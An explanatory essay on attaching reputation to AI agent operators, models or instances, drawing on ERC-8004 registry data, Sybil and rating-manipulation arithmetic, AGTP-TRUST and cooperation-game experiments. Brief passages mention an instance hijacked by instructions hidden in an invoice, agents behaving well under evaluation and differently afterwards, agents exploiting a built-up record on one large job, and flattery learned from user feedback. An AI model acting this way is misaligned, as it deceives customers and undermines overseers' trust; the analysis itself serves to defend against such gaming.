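# Whether reputation should attach to the operator, the model or the agent instance

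## What are the operator, the model and the instance, and what is reputation for?

A reputation system collects reports of how a party behaved in past dealings, combines them, and shows the result to people deciding whether to deal with that party. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run one, and nearly every online marketplace now does. Their designers had people and firms in mind, and a person or firm usually has one history, kept under one name unless the name changes. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, don't fit this design well. A company can run thousands of copies of the same agent, start new ones at almost no cost, and shut each down after a few tasks. If one copy loses a customer's money, whoever keeps the scores must record the loss under the company, the AI model the agent runs on, or that single copy. That choice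 determines what later customers can learn from a score and who has reason to worry about a bad one.

### The units and how they overlap

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model plus two layers of ordinary software. The "harness" runs the loop in which the model plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. The "scaffold" supplies tools, memory and access to outside services. Two companies can therefore build very different agents on the same model.

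A bookkeeping company that sells invoice checking illustrates the terms. When a customer uploads a month of invoices, the company starts an agent that compares them with the bank records and flags any mismatches. When the work is finished, the company shuts the agent down. The company is the operator because it runs the agents, pays for them and takes their earnings. The developer is the laboratory that trained the underlying network. Some laboratories also sell agent services, which makes them both developer and operator. The model is a particular version of the trained network. An instance is a running copy of the model with its own instructions, tools, memory and task. The registered identity is the name or cryptographic key under which the company lists its service in a marketplace.

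Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call the operator a "deployer" in *IDs for AI Systems*, which proposes giving AI systems something like serial numbers. They define an instance as a context window (the text the model is working from) together with the user who started it, so a chatbot user who regenerates an answer creates a new instance. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out memory. Reid and colleagues' looser definition, a running agent with its own context, is therefore more useful for agents that keep notes from one task to the next.

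An instance normally belongs to one operator, but an operator can use several models and a model can serve many operators. The bookkeeping company may send routine invoices to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a large model from another developer. Thousands of other operators, some careful and some crooked, use that large model at the same time. The marketplace listing covers every instance the company has ever started, and it keeps its old rating when the company moves to a newer model. A chain of companies can also be involved, as in the case Chan and colleagues mention, where one deployer runs a system for a second, who modifies it and sells it on. The closest match to an operator there is the company that deals with the customer and keeps the earnings, though the boundary is not sharp.

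The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story, set in 2030, that shows how quickly counting AI actors becomes a practical problem. A householder lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model, while a group of small open-source agents probes nearby routers. Three months later federal agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the connection. The story could contain one AI actor, eighteen, or more, depending on what is counted.

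Labelling every instance would help an investigator, but it would not settle what the record should attach to. Chan and colleagues compare their proposal to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about all Boeing 747s. An instance's identifier can likewise link to incidents filed under that instance, the user behind it, one version of the system, or all versions.

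Two well-known manoeuvres exploit the gap between a party and the name it acts under. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an entity, the actual participant in a network, from the identities it presents to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges many identities to pass as many independent participants. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) describes users who do this continually to escape the consequences of their behaviour. Both manoeuvres matter more where identities are easy to obtain, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agent markets, notes that one economic entity may then run many agents at once.

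### Prediction and deterrence

Reputation does two jobs, which economists have largely studied in separate literatures. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) surveys that work and organises it around what the buyer cannot see.

Sometimes buyers cannot see a trait that the seller can do little to change, such as a consultant's intelligence or a chef's talent. They learn about it from the results and adjust their expectations. Reputation here is a prediction, and it would be useful even if the seller never knew it existed. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis give the example of a finished film, whose quality is settled, so reviews only help people decide whether to watch it.

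In other cases the buyer cannot see what the seller chooses to do. A restaurant owner can buy fresh ingredients or cheap ones, and the diner learns of the choice too late. The prospect of losing business restrains the owner, provided word gets round and the future business is worth more than the saving. Reputation of this kind is a deterrent, and it is stronger when the seller has more future business to lose. Suppose cutting a corner saves $3 on one job, and every later job brings $1 of profit. A seller who is certain to be caught and lose all later business will still cut the corner with two jobs left, but not with two hundred.

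Agent services, like most real sellers, combine a fixed trait with a choice of effort. A given version of a model resembles the film, since bad reviews do not change the network once training is finished. The operator is closer to the restaurant owner, because it decides which model to buy, how much checking to pay for, which tools to provide and whether to mention known faults. A customer who receives a botched reconciliation sees the combined result of the model's ability and the operator's effort, and usually cannot tell the two apart.

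Prediction and deterrence place different requirements on the unit that carries the record, and one unit may not meet both. For prediction, the unit should stay the same between the recorded tasks and the next one, and it needs enough recorded tasks to base a prediction on. For deterrence, it should be a party that could have prevented the misconduct and has future business to lose.

If the bookkeeping company replaces its model overnight with a cheaper one, its long record under the old model may no longer predict the quality of its work. But the record still deters bad work as much as before, because the company can still lose its customers. That risk may be the only reason it tests the cheaper model before switching.

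Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and the instance that reads it then mishandles every later file in the batch. Chan and colleagues list this kind of hijacking among the reasons separate instances of one system can behave differently. The instance's own recent record is the best predictor of what it will do next, and the company's average would largely hide that record. But a ruined score for that instance does the company little harm if the company can replace it with a new one.

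A record filed under the model is useful to a customer facing an operator with no history, since the model's results elsewhere give at least a rough idea of what it can do. But when one operator's negligence lowers the model's score, it hurts every operator that uses the model, including those that check their output carefully. The developer has a reason to repair faults in the model but little power over a bookkeeper who skips the final check.

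Arbel and colleagues address the same difficulty in law by separating "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another as an agent with its own goals. They argue that the law needs both, because people cannot fully control the agents they deploy, and a sanction on the wrong AI will not deter the one that misbehaved. This assumes that AI agents respond to sanctions, which is contested. Penalties on operators, too, deter only if they reach someone who could have acted otherwise.

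Anyone designing a reputation system should also heed Bar-Isaac and Tadelis's warning to ask "reputation for what". An agent can be accurate with invoices and careless with bank details, so a single score for both will mislead some buyers. Outcomes may also be hard to record. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a buyer can check some work automatically, such as a formal mathematical proof, but open-ended research requires either costly oversight or a highly trusted agent. Buyers therefore most need a track record for the work whose results are hardest to record. The arithmetic below sets this problem aside and assumes that every task clearly succeeds or fails.

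### The simplest trust score

Many formulas turn a record into a score. One of the simplest comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, a paper on electronic commerce. Before any evidence arrives, the score-keeper treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each outcome then shifts the weight towards higher or lower rates. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the average of the rates that remain plausible, each weighted by its probability, is

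trust score = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Jøsang and Ismail work through a case of seven good outcomes and one bad, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. Short records look like this:

| Tasks | Successes | Failures | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
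| 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.77 |

The 0.50 in the top row reflects a lack of information about the agent, not evidence that it fails half the time. With five tasks, a single failure lowers the score by 0.14. Even a perfect record is weak evidence at that length, since an agent that fails 30% of its tasks will still complete five in a row about one time in six. Five successes out of five and eighteen out of twenty give practically the same score, but the evidence behind them is quite different. On the same assumptions, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true success rate is below 61% for the shorter record, and the same chance that it is below 73% for the longer one. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell these records apart, so a sensible display would also show the number of tasks.

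The formula also assumes that the underlying success rate is constant. To allow for changes in behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail propose a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 that gives older feedback less weight. At 1 all feedback counts equally, and at 0 only the latest outcome counts. The factor is poorly suited to a registered identity that stays the same when its model changes, because the behaviour changes on a particular day but the older feedback loses weight gradually.

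### Two thousand instances

The standard example from here on is a simplified version of the bookkeeping company. The operator runs 2,000 instances of one model and shuts each one down after 20 tasks. Each task has an independent 10% chance of failing. Real copies of one model share weaknesses, so their failures would tend to cluster, but assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple. About 4,000 of the 40,000 tasks fail.

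One of those failures is a duplicate payment that an instance overlooked, and the customer reports it. On whose record does it go?

If the marketplace files the failure under the instance, it is one of roughly two failures in a record of 20 tasks. By chance alone, about 243 of the 2,000 instances will finish with no failures and a score of 0.95, while about 86 will have five or more failures and a score of 0.73 or lower. All the instances are equally reliable by construction, so a customer who pays extra for a high-scoring one does not get a more reliable one. No customer can use a full record of 20 tasks either, because the instance is gone once the record is complete. The first customer sees no outcomes and the last sees 19, with an average of 9.5 across all 20 tasks.

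If the overlooked payment is recorded against the operator, it joins a pooled record of 40,000 tasks. The operator's score is 0.90, give or take about a third of a percentage point, and it remains available when the next 2,000 instances start work. If the payment is recorded against the model instead, it is pooled with the results of every other operator that uses the same version, most of which had no say in how the bookkeeping company checks its invoices.

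## Where do agent systems attach reputation today?

ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, attaches reputation to a numbered token rather than to the operator, the model or the agent instance. The overlooked payment would go on the record of a token that the bookkeeping company owns, and the company decides what that token represents.

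A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single company can alter or delete its entries. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, says agents need such a ledger because they have no middleman. Marketplaces keep reviews in their own databases, which are little help to an agent that deals with strangers across many companies. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025. The standard is still formally a draft, though its identity and reputation registries now run on more than twenty networks. Its designers pulled back a third registry, meant for independent checks of an agent's work, to rework it.

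### A token that collects feedback

To register an agent, the owner pays a network fee and receives a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique ledger entry that belongs to one wallet at a time. A wallet is a cryptographic key with a public address, and anyone can create any number of them for free. The token points to a file that lists the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where other programs can reach it. The owner can replace that file at any time.

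After a job, the customer can post feedback. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), each feedback entry includes the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address, a numerical value, two tags naming what the value measures, and an optional link to fuller evidence such as a payment receipt. There is no official score; whoever looks up an agent chooses which reviewers and tags to count, and the registry returns the mean of those entries. A reviewer who revokes an entry removes it from the mean but not from the ledger.

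The registry's one firm rule about reviewers is that it rejects feedback from the wallet that owns the token and from any wallet the owner has authorised to manage it. (The standard calls these authorised wallets "operators", which refers to their permissions, not to the business behind the agent.) The rule compares addresses, so an owner can still praise the agent from a second wallet funded with a few cents.

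The record therefore attaches to the registered identity, and the owner decides how that identity relates to the operator, the model and the instance. The bookkeeping company could register one token for its whole service, which would put all 40,000 outcomes on one record. That record would work much like an operator's record for as long as the company kept the token. The company could instead register 2,000 tokens, one per instance, or one for each brand name it uses. Existing registrants differ in this way. Olas, an agent platform, holds 605 tokens on the Base network and links each to a distinct service, while another platform, Purr-Fect Claw, registers identities for individual cloud instances. A customer who sees a score of 90 cannot tell from the score whether it belongs to a whole service, a brand or a single instance.

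The model is even harder to identify. The owner doesn't have to record a change of model, so a switch to a cheaper one, like the bookkeeping company's, may leave no trace. Here the buyer may not even know that a company is involved.

A token can also cover only part of an agent's activity. Each network keeps its own registry, so an agent with a long history on one network starts with no reputation on the next. An operator with a bad record can escape it by moving to another network.

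### Reputations for sale

The first version of the standard had a somewhat closer tie to the operator. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) originally defined an identity as a number, a wallet address and a web domain, though users had to check for themselves that the domain was genuine. Customers could leave feedback only if the agent authorised them, which connected reviews to accepted jobs but let the agent choose its reviewers. The draft listed turning identities into transferable tokens only as a possible future direction.

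The later specification, published by Ethereum, adopted the idea and lets the owner transfer the token. The feedback stays with the token, but the registry clears the agent's payment address at each transfer. A buyer therefore takes over the seller's reputation and enters a new address to receive payments.

Selling a token makes its history a worse predictor of behavior, since the new owner may run a different model with less checking. The effect on deterrence is less clear. An owner who hopes to sell a clean identity has a reason to keep it clean even when about to leave the business, but a buyer who wants to cheat can buy the trust that makes cheating profitable. Singh advises checking for changes of ownership before relying on a token's history.

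It is easy to check whether a registered agent has changed wallets, but hard to tell what the change means. The *Agent8* page on RNWY's website, which tracks registered agents, shows that an identity with about 1,200 reviews had changed wallets six times within roughly two months of registration. Those transfers could be sales, or one owner moving a token between wallets.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would add an identity that its holder cannot transfer. An agent registers once, then links its tokens on other networks to that identity by signing with the owner's key. This would make an agent's history harder to leave behind on one network and harder to sell, although a seller could still hand over the key.

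### What the registrations contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how people use the registry. Its dataset covers every identity and feedback event on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base networks, from the start of each deployment to 13 May 2026. It also includes the files that tokens and reviews point to, and data on fees and on payments made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other over the web.

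| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file with a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Identities owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
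| Rated agents with no feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The 173,473 registrations are a poor guide to the number of working agents. On Ethereum, 53% of the tokens point to no file, and those that still have none after a day rarely get one later. The share with a service is small everywhere, and may still be an overestimate. Xiong and colleagues' abstract describes these services as live, but the count includes any service declared in a file, whether or not anything responds at its address.

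Many identities were created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half the total, and the largest created 182. On Base, 829 bulk transactions created 7.8% of the chain's identities. BNB Smart Chain had almost no bulk transactions.

The ownership figures count wallets, so they can overstate or understate the number of operators. Some of the largest holders are platforms that register tokens on behalf of others. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, so counting it as a single operator would be a mistake. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership looks widely spread, yet one template description of a trading agent recurs in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on that network. The registry doesn't show whether those tokens belong to thousands of customers of one product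 or to one party with thousands of wallets.

### The price of a good score

A dishonest operator needs praise as well as a registered identity, and Xiong and colleagues show that a little praise is enough.

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and somebody wants the average to be *t*. A single extra rating will do it if its value is

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The registry accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so a single rating can nearly always be large enough to cancel out all the others. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would pull that average down to zero.

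A reader can defend against this by ignoring values above 100 or below 0. The attacker then needs several ratings of 100, and the number is

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with five ratings that average 88 needs one more top rating to reach 90 (5 × 2 / 10 = 1). Most agents have similarly short records. On each network, the median agent needs one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer. At the median fee, one rating costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

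Xiong and colleagues compare this price with agents' income. Among agents on Base to which they could attribute payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but the comparison doesn't show that it is profitable, because the $0.70 is all of the agent's measured income, not the extra income from a better score. The study also doesn't establish whether buyers act on these scores.

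The averages are also unreliable for more innocent reasons. The standard lets developers record whatever they like in the value field, and some record revenue in dollars. Under the tag "review", some people use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. All 2,946 entries under the tag "trade" on Base are zero. For 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found practically no correlation between their scores on the two chains (0.05). Score inflation partly explains this, since nearly all these agents score between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain and so differ very little there.

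Few of the entries show that any work took place, as 98.7% to 100% of them, depending on the network, cite neither a payment nor a specific task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone the type of payment that x402 uses, though some of the others could have paid by other means or used a free agent. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis on an Ethereum research forum, also found that ordinary wallets write most of the feedback and that agents rarely rate one another.

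### How sure is the Sybil count?

A new wallet cannot post a review until somebody sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for Sybil attacks by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, then to the address that first funded that one, and so on back to a root. They flagged every reviewer who shared a root with another reviewer. The method also links wallets on different networks when the same address funded them.

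A shared source of money is weaker evidence than a shared owner. People who buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange may receive their first coins from the same withdrawal wallet without knowing each other. The study excludes smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but an exchange's wallet is usually an ordinary account, so it would not be excluded.

The payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 feedback entries cite a payment, and the method flags 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues take this to mean that a self-declared receipt proves little, because nobody verifies it. But 669 of the 770 entries carry a payment code, and these codes match settled payments, all but one of which went into the same escrow account. So at least 612 of the flagged entries cite a real payment. The reviewers may have staged these payments or copied the codes from other people's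 payments, or the method may have flagged genuine customers whose wallets a single platform had funded.

However, the behaviour of the largest groups is hard to explain as ordinary reviewing. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents, and almost three quarters of the entries gave the same score, 70. On Base, one party funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then posted nothing more. The funding rule ignores contracts as funders, so it would ordinarily miss these wallets. The method can therefore undercount as well as overcount. The safest reading of the 90.6% on Base is that nine in ten reviewers share a funding source with other reviewers, and that many of them are automated.

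If the flags are correct, removing the flagged feedback leaves very little reputation data. On Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents would have no feedback left. Ethereum fares better overall, but not among agents with a declared service, which are the ones a buyer might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these agents. Among those that also had other feedback, the flagged entries had raised the median score by about 16 points.

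Some of the flagged entries do not look like self-promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by a median of 9 points among agents that also had other feedback. Someone trying to promote those agents would probably not have given them scores in the 70s. The entries may be automated filler, perhaps written to make a network or a reviewing service look busy, but the motive cannot be determined from the data.

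### Tracing a token to its operator

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry limit influence per "principal", the party behind the wallets, instead of per address. The registry would group reviewers by common funding or verified identity and cap how much each group can contribute to a score. It already bars an owner's wallet from rating the owner's agent, and would extend that ban to every wallet in the owner's funding group.

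With this change, the registry would take account of operators, but only as reviewers. If the bookkeeping company registered 2,000 tokens, it would still have 2,000 separate records, each with its own score. The same tracing could group the tokens too, but mistakes would do more harm. A cap that treats an exchange's customers as one reviewer only discards some honest feedback, while merging their records would hold unrelated customers responsible for each other's failures. A determined operator could also avoid being grouped by funding its wallets from several exchanges.

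Tracing an agent's earnings also often fails to identify its operator. Some agents work through the Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow service that holds the customer's money until the job is finished and then pays an address on file for that job. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between those addresses and the wallets that registered agents declare.

### AGTP-TRUST and the credit bureau

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), also known as AGTP-TRUST, proposes verifying who is behind an agent at registration instead of inferring it afterwards. It sets out a trust score for agents that use AGTP, a proposed communication protocol. The document is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The latest version, dated 30 October 2026, is labelled an early working draft and is not a standard.

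Each registered agent has an identifier and a score between 0 and 1. The body that issues the score must sign and date it. A new agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60. The issuer chooses the formula, but Hood suggests factors such as the strength of the agent's proof of identity, its history of violating its permissions, and its time in service.

The agent also has a tier, separate from its score, that reflects how well the registering body checked its identity. The bookkeeping company could reach the top tier by publishing a record under its own web domain, which only the domain's controller can do. It could also have its registration entered in a public log, which requires no domain. In the second tier, a company only asserts that the agent belongs to it. The agent carries a warning and can do little beyond answering queries unless it has a further certificate. A third tier is for experiments.

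Hood deliberately keeps the tier and the score separate, so a well-identified agent can have a score of 0.30 and a poorly identified one 0.85. This is sensible because a buyer can know who runs an agent without knowing how well it works. It is less clear why the draft treats the two routes to the top tier as equally strong. A domain ties the agent to an organisation that customers may already know and that wants to protect its reputation. A log entry proves that a registration exists and that nobody has altered it, which is useful to an investigator but does not by itself identify anyone with a business to lose.

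The draft presents its scores as a counterpart to consumer credit ratings and suggests that existing credit bureaus issue them. A credit bureau can follow a borrower for decades because the borrower has one national identity number and cannot easily get another, whereas an operator can register a new agent. If an agent's score has fallen to 0.20, the operator benefits from replacing it with one that starts at 0.40 or above, unless the issuer links the new agent to its owner's history. The agent's identity document has an owner field, but it may be empty, and the draft sets no rule for how an owner's history should affect a new agent's score.

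Hood recommends that, before paying, a buyer disregard any score more than 30 seconds old, yet issuers need to refresh their scores only every five minutes. A recent date on a score also shows only when the issuer computed it, not how old the evidence behind it is.

In the table, "cost of a new unit" is what an operator must spend to get one more identity with a blank record. Quicknode notes that ERC-8004 registration fees are far lower on networks such as Base than on Ethereum itself.

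| System | Unit scored | Cost of a new unit | Who can link units to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004, as deployed | Registered identity (a transferable token) | A network fee | Anyone can see the owner's wallet; the party behind it must be inferred from funding or disclosed by a platform |
| ERC-8004 with a cap per funding group (proposed) | Registered identity, with reviewers counted by group | A network fee for an identity; a separate source of money for a new group of reviewers | Anyone who can trace the funding, with errors in both directions |
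| TAP (proposed) | Registered identity that its holder cannot transfer | A network fee and a new account | Anyone can see which tokens share an owner's key, but not whose key it is |
| AGTP-TRUST, domain route (draft) | Registered agent | No price set; needs a certificate and control of a domain, which can probably serve for many agents | Anyone who looks up the domain record |
| AGTP-TRUST, log route (draft) | Registered agent | No price set; needs a certificate and a log entry, but no domain | The registering body, and others if the agent declares its owner |

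## Can an agent itself be deterred by losing its reputation?

An agent can respond to its own reputation while it is running, but the effect seldom lasts after it stops. Lasting deterrence therefore has to work through someone else, usually the operator. Some proposals still rely on the agent's own reputation. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for a blockchain-based economy of AI agents, notes that agents start with no assets and so could not get credit. It proposes letting them pledge their reputation as collateral, with damage to that reputation as the penalty for default. This protects a lender only if someone cares about the damage.

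A penalty can deter misconduct only if the party that bears it still exists when it is imposed, is made worse off by it, and could have avoided it by acting differently.

### Instance, model and operator

The bookkeeping company shuts down each instance of its agent after 20 tasks. If an instance pays an invoice twice and the customer notices at the end of the month, that instance no longer exists. Even an immediate complaint after the fifteenth task can affect only the remaining five. An agent's behaviour may also change within those 20 tasks. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) traces this inconsistency to the underlying language models, which keep no memory of their own, vary from run to run and are sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues) describes agents that abandon their assigned role in conversation with another agent and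 begin to mirror it.

Whether a bad score leaves an agent instance worse off depends on its goals. If its instructions include protecting its rating, it will probably weigh the rating against its other goals, and it can adjust its work while running. Without such an instruction, the score may be irrelevant to its goals.

A model lasts longer than its instances, but only its developer can retrain it in response to a bad score, and the developer, not the model, loses sales.

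The operator ordinarily meets all three conditions, because the bookkeeping company outlives its instances, has customers to lose and can change how its agents work. *Tempting the Agent* adds, however, that the sooner whoever controls an agent can get back to business after misconduct, the less the prospect of losing a reputation deters them.

### The case against agent reputation

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot govern language-model agents. The paper starts from reputation among people, where a person's record of past conduct affects whether they get more work and so influences what they do next.

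This loop has eight preconditions. The person must keep one identity, behave consistently, deal with the community repeatedly and be hurt by a loss of standing. A new identity must be hard to get. Others must be able to observe the person's conduct, both sides must remember it, and onlookers must learn from the penalties. Hu and colleagues argue that people meet these conditions because each has a single body that persists, can suffer and is hard to copy.

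Agents differ in four ways. First, an agent is made up of parts, including a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. Second, its character depends on its instructions and can drift during a conversation. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Third, whatever an agent learns from a penalty is stored in its current context or in a file that the operator can erase. Fourth, the operator can copy or replace the agent at almost no cost.

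Hu and colleagues conclude that agents lack four properties that reputation needs:

- Identifiability. A name or key identifies the account, but the parts behind it determine the behaviour, and they can change without notice.
- Predictability. Past conduct is a poor guide when the parts change or the agent drifts. An agent may also behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards.
- Credibility. A good score can therefore mislead. An agent can build a record in hours from many small jobs and exploit it on one large job.
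- Rehabilitability. A penalty does not reform the agent, because nothing in it changes durably.

The "virtual jail" thought experiment illustrates the last property. In it, an agent's context includes a statement that the agent has served a punishment for past misconduct. The agent may write a convincing apology and promise to do better, but it loses the lesson when the context is gone. Removing the agent from service also achieves little, since its operator can start an identical copy in seconds.

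Hu and colleagues also compare scoring an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personality states share one body. Courts have never settled whether to hold the personality or the body responsible. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because they have no common body. For a commercial agent, though, the operator's bank account can serve much the same purpose as a body, since a penalty can be charged to it whichever instance misbehaved.

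Reputation restrains companies even though they have no bodies, so lacking a body doesn't by itself show that an agent can't be deterred. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people, because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. But a company that runs agents has shareholders, executives and employees too. The argument is therefore strong against punishing an agent instance but much weaker against giving a reputation score to the company that runs it.

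### Constraints instead of scores

Hu and colleagues propose replacing reputation with protocols that constrain agents in advance. The protocols cryptographically tie an agent's identity to its current model, instructions, tools and memory. They also monitor the agent's actions and restrict, isolate or stop it when it departs from a declared specification.

Such a system could have prevented the duplicate payment by having software compare each invoice number with those already paid and block the second transfer. No one would have needed to trust the instance or punish it afterwards.

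Errors of judgment are harder to block. If an agent files an expense under the wrong heading, each step may be permitted even though the result is wrong. Customers also can't learn which of two agents does better work from the fact that both stay within the same limits, so buyers would still want some record of results.

The proposal also keeps a form of reputation. Any change to an agent's parts would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation, so the record would belong to a particular configuration. That would help buyers when an operator changes the model under an old name. But an agent that keeps notes changes its memory with every task, so a strict rule would reset its record each time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they have not settled how fine-grained the rule should be.

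### Agents in cooperation games

Experiments can test a narrower question, whether agents behave better while others are judging them. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) put 20 agents into three games and ran each game five times. All the agents in the main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Ten were described as self-interested and ten as public-spirited.

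The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents received 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and its partner nothing, so defecting always earned more points in a single round. In the second game, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that helped the community but inconvenienced its members. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee either shared it as agreed or kept more.

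In RepuNet, Ren and colleagues' reputation system, each agent writes an assessment of its partner after an encounter, with a score from −1 to 1. The agent also assesses itself, decides whether to stay connected to the partner, and may gossip to others. The table gives the average cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
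| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without reputation, but their figures show this only where gossip was also missing. The main contrast also appeared with two other models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

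These effects are large, but deterrence is only one possible cause. RepuNet also lets agents choose their partners, so cooperators can find one another and cut off defectors. This protects cooperators from exploitation even if no agent cares about its own reputation.

The energy programme gives some evidence that agents changed their conduct. Each agent decided for itself whether to join, regardless of its partners, so choosing better partners could not directly raise participation. If only the ten public-spirited agents had joined, participation would have been 50%. It averaged 85%, or 17 of the 20 agents, so at least seven self-interested agents must typically have joined.

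Concern for reputation might explain the change in behaviour, but other explanations are possible. The self-assessment instructions list trustworthiness and willingness to help among the criteria, so the agents may simply have followed them as guidance on how to behave. Some agents may have been persuaded by their partners or have mirrored them, as in the conversations Shekkizhar and colleagues studied. None of Ren and colleagues' comparisons removes only the self-assessment or only the choice of partners, so the results show that the system as a whole changes behaviour, but not how much of the change is due to deterrence.

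Another doubt is whether agents that share a model are separate players. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, argues that predictions from game theory depend on who counts as one. Its example is someone who holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make the hands fence. A real fight is difficult because the same person controls both sides. In Ren and colleagues' games, however, cooperation collapsed without RepuNet even though the agents shared a model.

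These games differ greatly from a market. Hu and colleagues object that RepuNet gives its agents persistent identities and stable configurations and leaves out deliberate manipulation. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, so cooperation depended mostly on agents' own experience of one another. The bookkeeping company's customers, however, may meet a new instance each time and must rely on what others report. *Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* studies this harder case, in which agents judge partners they have never met. It notes that classic reputation models assume fixed norms and central monitoring, which limits their use in decentralised systems.

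### How a score can work without the agent caring

A score can improve agents' conduct even if no instance minds losing it. Suppose the bookkeeping company's rating falls because of duplicate payments. The company examines the failures and adds an instruction to compare invoice numbers before paying. The next 2,000 instances all start with that instruction, though none of them has experienced a penalty. Here the company keeps the lesson that was lost in the virtual jail.

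The company can also retire an agent whose tools or memory cause trouble. This works if the replacement doesn't share the fault that caused the failures. If it does, the company has only replaced the agent with an equally faulty one that has a clean record.

Retraining is slower. A developer can use complaints about a model to train the next version, but training on customers' ratings may teach the model to please customers instead of doing the work well. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of ChatGPT that became excessively flattering in April 2025. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted its training signals, which included user feedback. An invoice checker trained on ratings could similarly learn to reassure customers about their accounts.

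Buyers can get better results by choosing better agents, even if no agent changes. Suppose half of all jobs go to agents that fail 5% of the time and half to agents that fail 20% of the time, for an overall failure rate of 12.5%. If buyers use scores to send 90% of jobs to the better group, the rate drops to 6.5%.

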